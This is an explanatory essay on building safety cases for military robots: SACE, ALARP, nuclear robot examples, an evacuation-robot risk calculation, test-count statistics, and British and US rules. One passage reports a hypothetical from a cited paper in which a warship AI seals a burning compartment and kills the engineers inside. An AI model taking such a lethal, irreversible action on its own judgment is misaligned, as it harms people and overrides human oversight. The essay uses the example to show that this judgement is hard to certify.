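Ukraine didn't choose its war, so there is little reason to worry that ground robots made it more willing to start one. When the alternative may be occupation, its government doesn't need lower casualties to make fighting acceptable. Asking its soldiers to carry water under fire to keep war dangerous enough to deter governments would punish them for someone else's decision.

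Safer methods can still influence a defender's choices, such as whether to raid a coast, attack a fortified position or keep fighting when offered a ceasefire. Saving soldiers could also strengthen the defender's negotiating position or deter the next invasion, so more willingness to fight isn't always bad.

The attacker can buy robots too. Some states told the United Nations that military AI might shift the balance from defence towards attack, but in Ukraine cheap drones have so far made it very hard for either army to advance. Robots may not make Russia much more willing to fight, since its government has already accepted enormous casualties. Moral hazard is a greater concern in countries where the public would punish the government for such losses and the government can choose whether to go to war.

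## How to build and test a safety case for such a system

A commander who accepts that a robot should go instead of a soldier must still decide whether a particular robot, with its current software, is safe enough for a particular road. Engineers who make similar decisions about reactors, aircraft and railways write a safety case. The method also works fairly well for robots, as long as conditions on the road stay close to what the engineers assumed.

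### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "this robot will not roll back onto the soldier unloading it". The *context* limits the claim to a model, a software version, a load and a type of ground. The *evidence* might be a record of 500 stops on a 20-degree slope in which the brake held every time. The *argument* connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the steepest unloading point on the route is 15 degrees, so a brake that holds at 20 should hold there.

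A reader needs the argument to tell whether the test reports cover the right thing. The reader can also check it for *defeaters*, doubts that would break the argument if they turned out to be true. For example, the test slope may have been dry while the real one is muddy, and a locked wheel slides on mud. The writer can respond by testing on mud, narrowing the claim to dry ground, or giving soldiers a block to put behind the wheels. If no response is good enough, either nobody uses the robot there or somebody senior knowingly accepts the risk.

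Under British rules, a risk must be both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, explain that engineers normally meet this test by following established good practice, and weigh costs against benefits only where no good practice fits. British courts count a measure as reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A robot's owner would have to supply a £20 wheel block that prevents crushed legs, but not spend £5 million to prevent one more bruise. A robot can therefore be much safer than a soldier with a backpack and still fail the test if its owner left out a cheap improvement.

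### SACE

Ordinary safety engineering mostly looks for parts that break. An autonomous robot can also do harm when every part works, because its software makes a bad decision. The University of York's SACE method (safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments) adds steps to deal with this. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the machines it covers with London's Docklands Light Railway, which is also autonomous and has a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off the railway's tracks and signals control its traffic, but a supply road has neither.

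SACE has eight phases, and engineers return to earlier ones whenever a later one reveals a problem. For a supply robot, they would first define the operating conditions, such as gravel roads, slopes under 15 degrees, no more than five centimetres of snow, and soldiers on foot nearby. They would then look for hazards by comparing, for each decision the robot makes, what is really there with what its software has registered.

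| | Software registers a clear road | Software registers a person |
|---|---|---|
| The road is clear | Drives on, correctly | Stops for no reason |
| A person is in the road | Hits the person | Stops, correctly |

In a warehouse, stopping for no reason is a nuisance. On a road that enemy drones watch, it could kill a wounded passenger.

The third phase produces a plan for operating safely despite these hazards, and the fourth turns that plan into requirements, such as stopping at least two metres from any person. The fifth applies the requirements to the design. For example, the camera software might have to detect a person at 15 metres, and the brakes would then have to stop the robot before it came within two metres. In the sixth phase, engineers check whether the plan still works when something fails, such as when mud covers a lens. The seventh covers what the robot does outside its operating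 conditions, for example in deep snow, when it may be impossible to hand control back to a person. The eighth tests whether the finished robot meets its requirements.

McDermid and colleagues admit that the method does not specify precisely how much evidence is enough. The first phase is also difficult to get right. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) say in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* that how to confirm that a description of operating conditions is valid is an open research question. An enemy makes this even harder because they can deliberately change the conditions.

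Engineers may also define the system too narrowly. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects supported by a York programme and found that only one used a method for studying the wider system of people, tools and organisations around the technology. For an evacuation robot, that system includes the frightened soldiers who load it and break its antennas.

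### The robotic glovebox

A glovebox is a sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) applied SACE to a version in which two robot arms do the handling. The hardware was real but the AI was hypothetical, so an error in the analysis could not hurt anyone. The AI would use cameras on the box and on an arm to find a sample, then take it through cutting, cleaning and packaging.

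The full set of tasks proved too large, so the team chose four: moving the arm, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample, and classifying objects. They found that an arm carrying an object might not stop when its own mounting frame was in the way. The collision could damage the frame and break the seal of the glovebox, so they required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. In another scenario, the arm grasped a radioactive object with the wrong tool attached, which could spread contamination. To prevent this, they required the robot to make sure it has the right tool before it grasps anything.

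Neither requirement clearly needs AI. A simple sensor could identify the tool, and because the frame doesn't move, fixed limits on the arm's travel could prevent most collisions with it. The team reached a similar conclusion about the whole project, finding that ordinary automation with predefined steps could easily replace the AI's decisions in a significant number of cases. Adding AI could even make a robust system less safe.

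They were about 40% of the way through when they reported, and they expected the AI safety case to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance. Much of the effort falls in the early phases, so the remaining 60% may go faster. SACE gave them no way to confirm that they had thought of every relevant condition, so they relied on colleagues to review their list of conditions.

They also concluded that engineers can't apply SACE once the hardware is chosen, because the analysis has to shape the design. That requirement is hard to meet, since they noted that few autonomous systems are designed from scratch. It would be even harder to meet in Ukraine, where units add cameras and satellite terminals to nearly every robot after it arrives.

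A glovebox is also one of the easiest settings for an autonomous robot. Its operators control the light, pressure and humidity inside, so few environmental conditions could endanger a person. A full analysis of a supply road would have to cover weather, craters, other soldiers and the enemy.

### The robot in the storage pond

Anderson and Dennis wrote an example safety case for a robot that surveys a pond where spent nuclear fuel lies under more than ten metres of water. The robot is hypothetical, so parts of the case contain placeholders where a real case would have documents. Anderson and Dennis considered splashes from the propellers, a breakdown that made the robot impossible to retrieve, and a hydrogen explosion at the surface, but concentrated on collisions with the pond or its contents. They assumed, from experience of such sites, that a collision would give a person a dose of less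 than 2 millisieverts.

Anderson and Dennis offer two ways to deal with collisions. The first is to surround the robot with flexible whiskers. If one touches something, it presses a switch that cuts the power to the propellers. The whiskers work independently of the AI, so the safety case doesn't have to show that the AI navigates well. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use this method now. It is crude, because it cuts the power even when the AI might have steered round the obstacle. If the switch trips too often, parts wear out and operators may be tempted to disable it.

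The second method lets the robot steer away from an obstacle when either of two detectors finds one. One detector is an image classifier, and the other is a separate sensor that uses conventional software. If each misses one obstacle in 100, and they miss independently, both miss only one in 10,000. However, using two detectors also produces more false alarms. If each raises one on 1% of runs, the robot takes needless action on nearly 2%.

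A controller that follows explicit rules then chooses how to avoid the obstacle. Engineers can check these rules with a *model checker*, a program that searches every state the rules allow for one in which the robot keeps driving towards an obstacle its sensors have detected. This can produce a mathematical proof about the rules, but the proof doesn't cover an obstacle that both sensors miss. A timer would stop the robot if avoidance took too long. Anderson and Dennis think the method isn't ready, mainly because suitable programming languages and checking tools don't yet exist. The framework they describe is academic software that depends on Java, a general-purpose language.

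The whiskers suit the pond because a robot can stop there without harming anyone. Stopping is more dangerous on a supply road, so battlefield robots need the second method more, but it isn't ready.

### "Safe to operate" and "operate safely"

In the Royal Navy, one set of organisations certifies that equipment is "safe to operate", and another trains people to "operate safely". *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2024) compares this to British roads, where a car needs a test certificate and its driver needs a licence.

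*Duty holders*, named people who are responsible for risks to life, stand above both sets of organisations. The greater the risk, the more senior the duty holder who has to accept it. Duty holders can also approve departures from civilian safety rules for military gain. Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely* traces this arrangement to the Haddon-Cave report of 2009, which examined the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 that killed 14 people. The report found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fatal danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

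Certifying equipment and its operator separately works for a handgun, the example used in *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025). Inspectors certify the gun, and trainers certify the soldier who decides when to fire. If software in the gun made that decision, the judgement that trainers normally assess would be part of the equipment.

In a grimmer example from the 2024 paper, a fire breaks out in a warship's machinery space, and the AI that runs the ship estimates that the engineers inside can neither put it out nor escape before it reaches leaking fuel. The AI seals the compartment and releases a gas that extinguishes the fire and saves the ship but kills the engineers. An equipment authority can check that the valves closed properly, and a training authority can examine a human chief engineer on when such a decision is right, but neither is equipped to examine the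 data used to train the software to make it.

Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely". A system would first receive interim accreditation for a specific environment. People would monitor it in service, and it would earn full accreditation only after extensive reliable use. The Navy could withdraw either accreditation at any time. This would make someone responsible for checking the software's judgement, but checking it would still be difficult. Spayne and colleagues consider buying systems that are autonomous by default unviable for now.

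A remotely driven robot causes much less trouble because the existing division between equipment and trained people covers both its hardware, such as the brakes and radio, and its driver. The Navy's rules fit remote operation fairly well, but they become harder to apply when software takes over the driver's decisions.

### A short case for an evacuation robot

Suppose a unit wants to use a robot to fetch wounded soldiers from one position. The context is a named model with a fixed software version, a three-kilometre route, night-time, and a conscious casualty whom an armoured ambulance can't reach. The top claim is that, in these conditions, fewer people will be hit if the unit sends the robot than if it sends a stretcher team.

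| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The ride doesn't make the injury much worse | Runs with an instrumented dummy, and a medic's limit on journey time |
| The robot gets stranded on fewer than 32% of runs | Records of every cargo run on the route, including the failures |
| If the control link fails, the robot drives itself to shelter | Tests in which a team cuts the link without warning at random points |
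| Soldiers at the position can load and secure a casualty | Timed drills with tired soldiers in the dark |

The 32% comes from comparing the robot with the stretcher team, using invented numbers. Four bearers carry the casualty, and each of the five people has a 5% chance of being hit. On the robot, the casualty has an 8% chance of being hit if the robot keeps moving and a 40% chance if it gets stranded. If it gets stranded, four bearers also go out to fetch the casualty, each at a 5% risk. Two operators each face a 0.1% risk.

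| Expected number of people hit | Stretcher team | Robot, stranded on 10% of runs | Robot, stranded on 40% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounded soldier | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.208 |
| Bearers | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Operators | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0.290 |

The robot is better overall as long as it gets stranded on fewer than about 32% of runs. But even if it gets stranded on only 10% of runs, it more than doubles the danger to the wounded soldier, and the benefit goes to the bearers. If no team would go anyway, the right comparison is with waiting.

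The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) allows a safety case to argue that, where AI replaces older technology or a human decision, the risk is no greater than before. This is more sensible than requiring zero risk, which would rule out the robot and leave the bearers to go on foot.

Jamming casts doubt on the third supporting claim. The team tested the claim by cutting the control link, but a real jammer may also block satellite navigation, and then the robot can't find the shelter. More robots would get stranded, and if the share rose from 10% to 40%, sending the stretcher team would be safer. The unit could repeat the tests with both signals jammed, and fit cameras that recognise the route. It could also narrow the context by keeping the robot at home when it detects jamming, although the enemy may start jamming during the trip. If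 the doubt remains, the commander at least knows which claim it affects and how much jamming would make the robot the worse choice.

### How many trials are enough

If a robot fails on a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *n* is large, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

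| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,750, and two raise it to about 6,300. A robot section that manages four runs on a good night would need 750 such nights to complete 3,000.

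Ukraine's robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than ten times the roughly 3,000 failure-free missions needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the official total can't establish that rate, because it leaves out failures. It also averages only 57 missions for each of Ukraine's 550 or so models. Even if a model had completed all 57 without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 5%.

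Software updates weaken the evidence further, because the runs before an update tested a different program. Engineers can reuse some of the old evidence if they show that the update didn't change the relevant part, but this is hard with a retrained neural network, where one change can affect behaviour anywhere. The enemy can also make old evidence out of date, even when the software stays the same.

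An average can also hide the conditions that matter most. Suppose a robot completes 2,900 runs without jamming and 100 with jamming, and never fails. The upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 across all runs, but 3 in 100 for the jammed runs alone.

Simulators can produce thousands of runs in an afternoon, but a simulated jammer behaves only as its programmers imagined. Recorded battlefield data is more realistic for testing image recognition. British companies are to gain access to a Ukrainian database of more than 6 million object detections, according to the Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. But a database of detections may contain few of the objects that nobody detected, so a model could score well on it and still miss well-hidden tanks.

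Simple safety devices are much quicker to test. A machine that pressed the pond robot's whisker switch once every ten seconds would reach 3,000 presses in a little over eight hours. Corrosion and dirt would need separate tests, but the short testing time shows why engineers prefer to base the safety claim on a simple guard.

The evacuation robot needs far fewer than 3,000 trials because its claim is much weaker: that its stranding rate is below 32%. Eight successful runs in a row would be enough to support that claim, since a robot with a 32% stranding rate would complete all eight only about 5% of the time. If one run failed, the robot would need 13 runs in total, with no other failures. The runs would have to be on the same route, under the jamming the unit expects, and recent enough that the enemy hadn't changed methods since.

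### The rules in Britain and the United States

The main British rule, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy, requires testers to cover the whole range of conditions in which the AI will work, including the extremes, and to show that it behaves safely outside them. After an update, they must test old abilities as well as new ones, because retraining can make a model lose something it could do before. The people responsible must also consider likely enemy action and decide whether the machine should shut down or keep operating after a failure. In some applications the gaps in the evidence will be too dangerous, and the policy forbids the use of AI in those cases.

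These are sensible requirements, but a covering note says the policy is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet meet the requirements should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says that by 2025 each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with its AI principles.

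The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, published in October 2025, gives more specific guidance for aviation. It covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, and suggests conventional software monitors to keep the whole system within bounds. It also acknowledges that AI software cannot be tested in every foreseeable condition. Developers therefore need good evidence about how they built it, and operators need to keep checking in service for signs that the safety case is wrong.

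In 2026 the British government began trying to make approval faster. In February the Ministry of Defence began a review aimed at making the regulatory system "as permissive and simple as possible" (Ministry of Defence, *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems*, 2026). The review covers safety and operating rules from development and testing to deployment (Ministry of Defence, *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence*). UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told* reports that the review was still under way in July, and that the ministry also expected help from a bill then before Parliament that would create regulatory "sandboxes", controlled settings with looser rules for trials. A separate proposal, in TheyWorkForYou's *Part 16E* (2026), would let authorised service members or civilian officials approve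 drone flights for testing.

The War on the Rocks commentary *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. British policy already requires tests, so enforcement may be the harder problem. The Ministry of Defence writes the policy, applies it and decides how far to depart from it.

The US directive on autonomous weapons, apparently still awaiting its 2026 update, requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, and retesting after software changes. But the Pentagon has less capacity to check this testing since a May 2025 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous size.

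### What delay costs

There is a serious argument for faster approval, because soldiers keep carrying stretchers while the robot awaits it. In the evacuation example, a robot that gets stranded on 10% of runs spares an average of 0.116 people from being hit per trip. At ten trips a month, a six-month delay means about seven more people hit. Civilian approvals can also be slow. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Red tape to be slashed for British robotics and defence innovators* gives the example of a company building inspection drones, which may need separate approvals for aviation, data protection and its industry's safety rules, which can take months.

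But the same calculation can favour waiting. If the robot gets stranded on half its runs, 0.342 people are hit per trip, and using it six months early would mean between five and six more people hit than with stretcher teams. Nobody knows beforehand which of the two robots they have. A small trial is often the easiest way to find out. It takes days or weeks and does much less harm than using the worse robot early or delaying the better one.

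A unit could start with a limited release. The robot would carry batteries along the evacuation route until it had completed the eight runs, and then carry casualties on that route only. The interim accreditation that Spayne and colleagues propose would give this a formal basis. If a battery run failed, the unit would lose some batteries and perhaps a robot, whereas the same failure with a casualty aboard might kill them.

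Approval on so little evidence is reasonable only if people keep watching the results. The unit should record every attempt and decide beforehand what would make it stop, such as two strandings in the next five runs. A robot with a 10% stranding rate would trigger that rule by bad luck about 8% of the time, while one with a 50% rate would trigger it 81% of the time. Some bad robots would get through the first five runs, so the unit would need to keep applying the rule.

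Fast updates also need monitoring. During the British Army's trial of AI mine detection, teams showed they could rapidly retrain the models to recognise new threats, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*. This helps when the enemy lays a new type of mine, but each retrained model should pass a test on the old types before use. An automated test on stored images could take only minutes.

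Armed robots need stricter proof because they can do more damage. A unit can learn from a supply robot's first few failures, but an armed robot's first failure may kill a patrol. Developers could run the recognition software with the gun disconnected, record what it would have fired at, and have people check the results. At ten encounters with friendly soldiers a day, collecting 3,000 would take 300 days, and a major update could mean starting again. Until the software passes, the army could use the robot with a person approving each shot.
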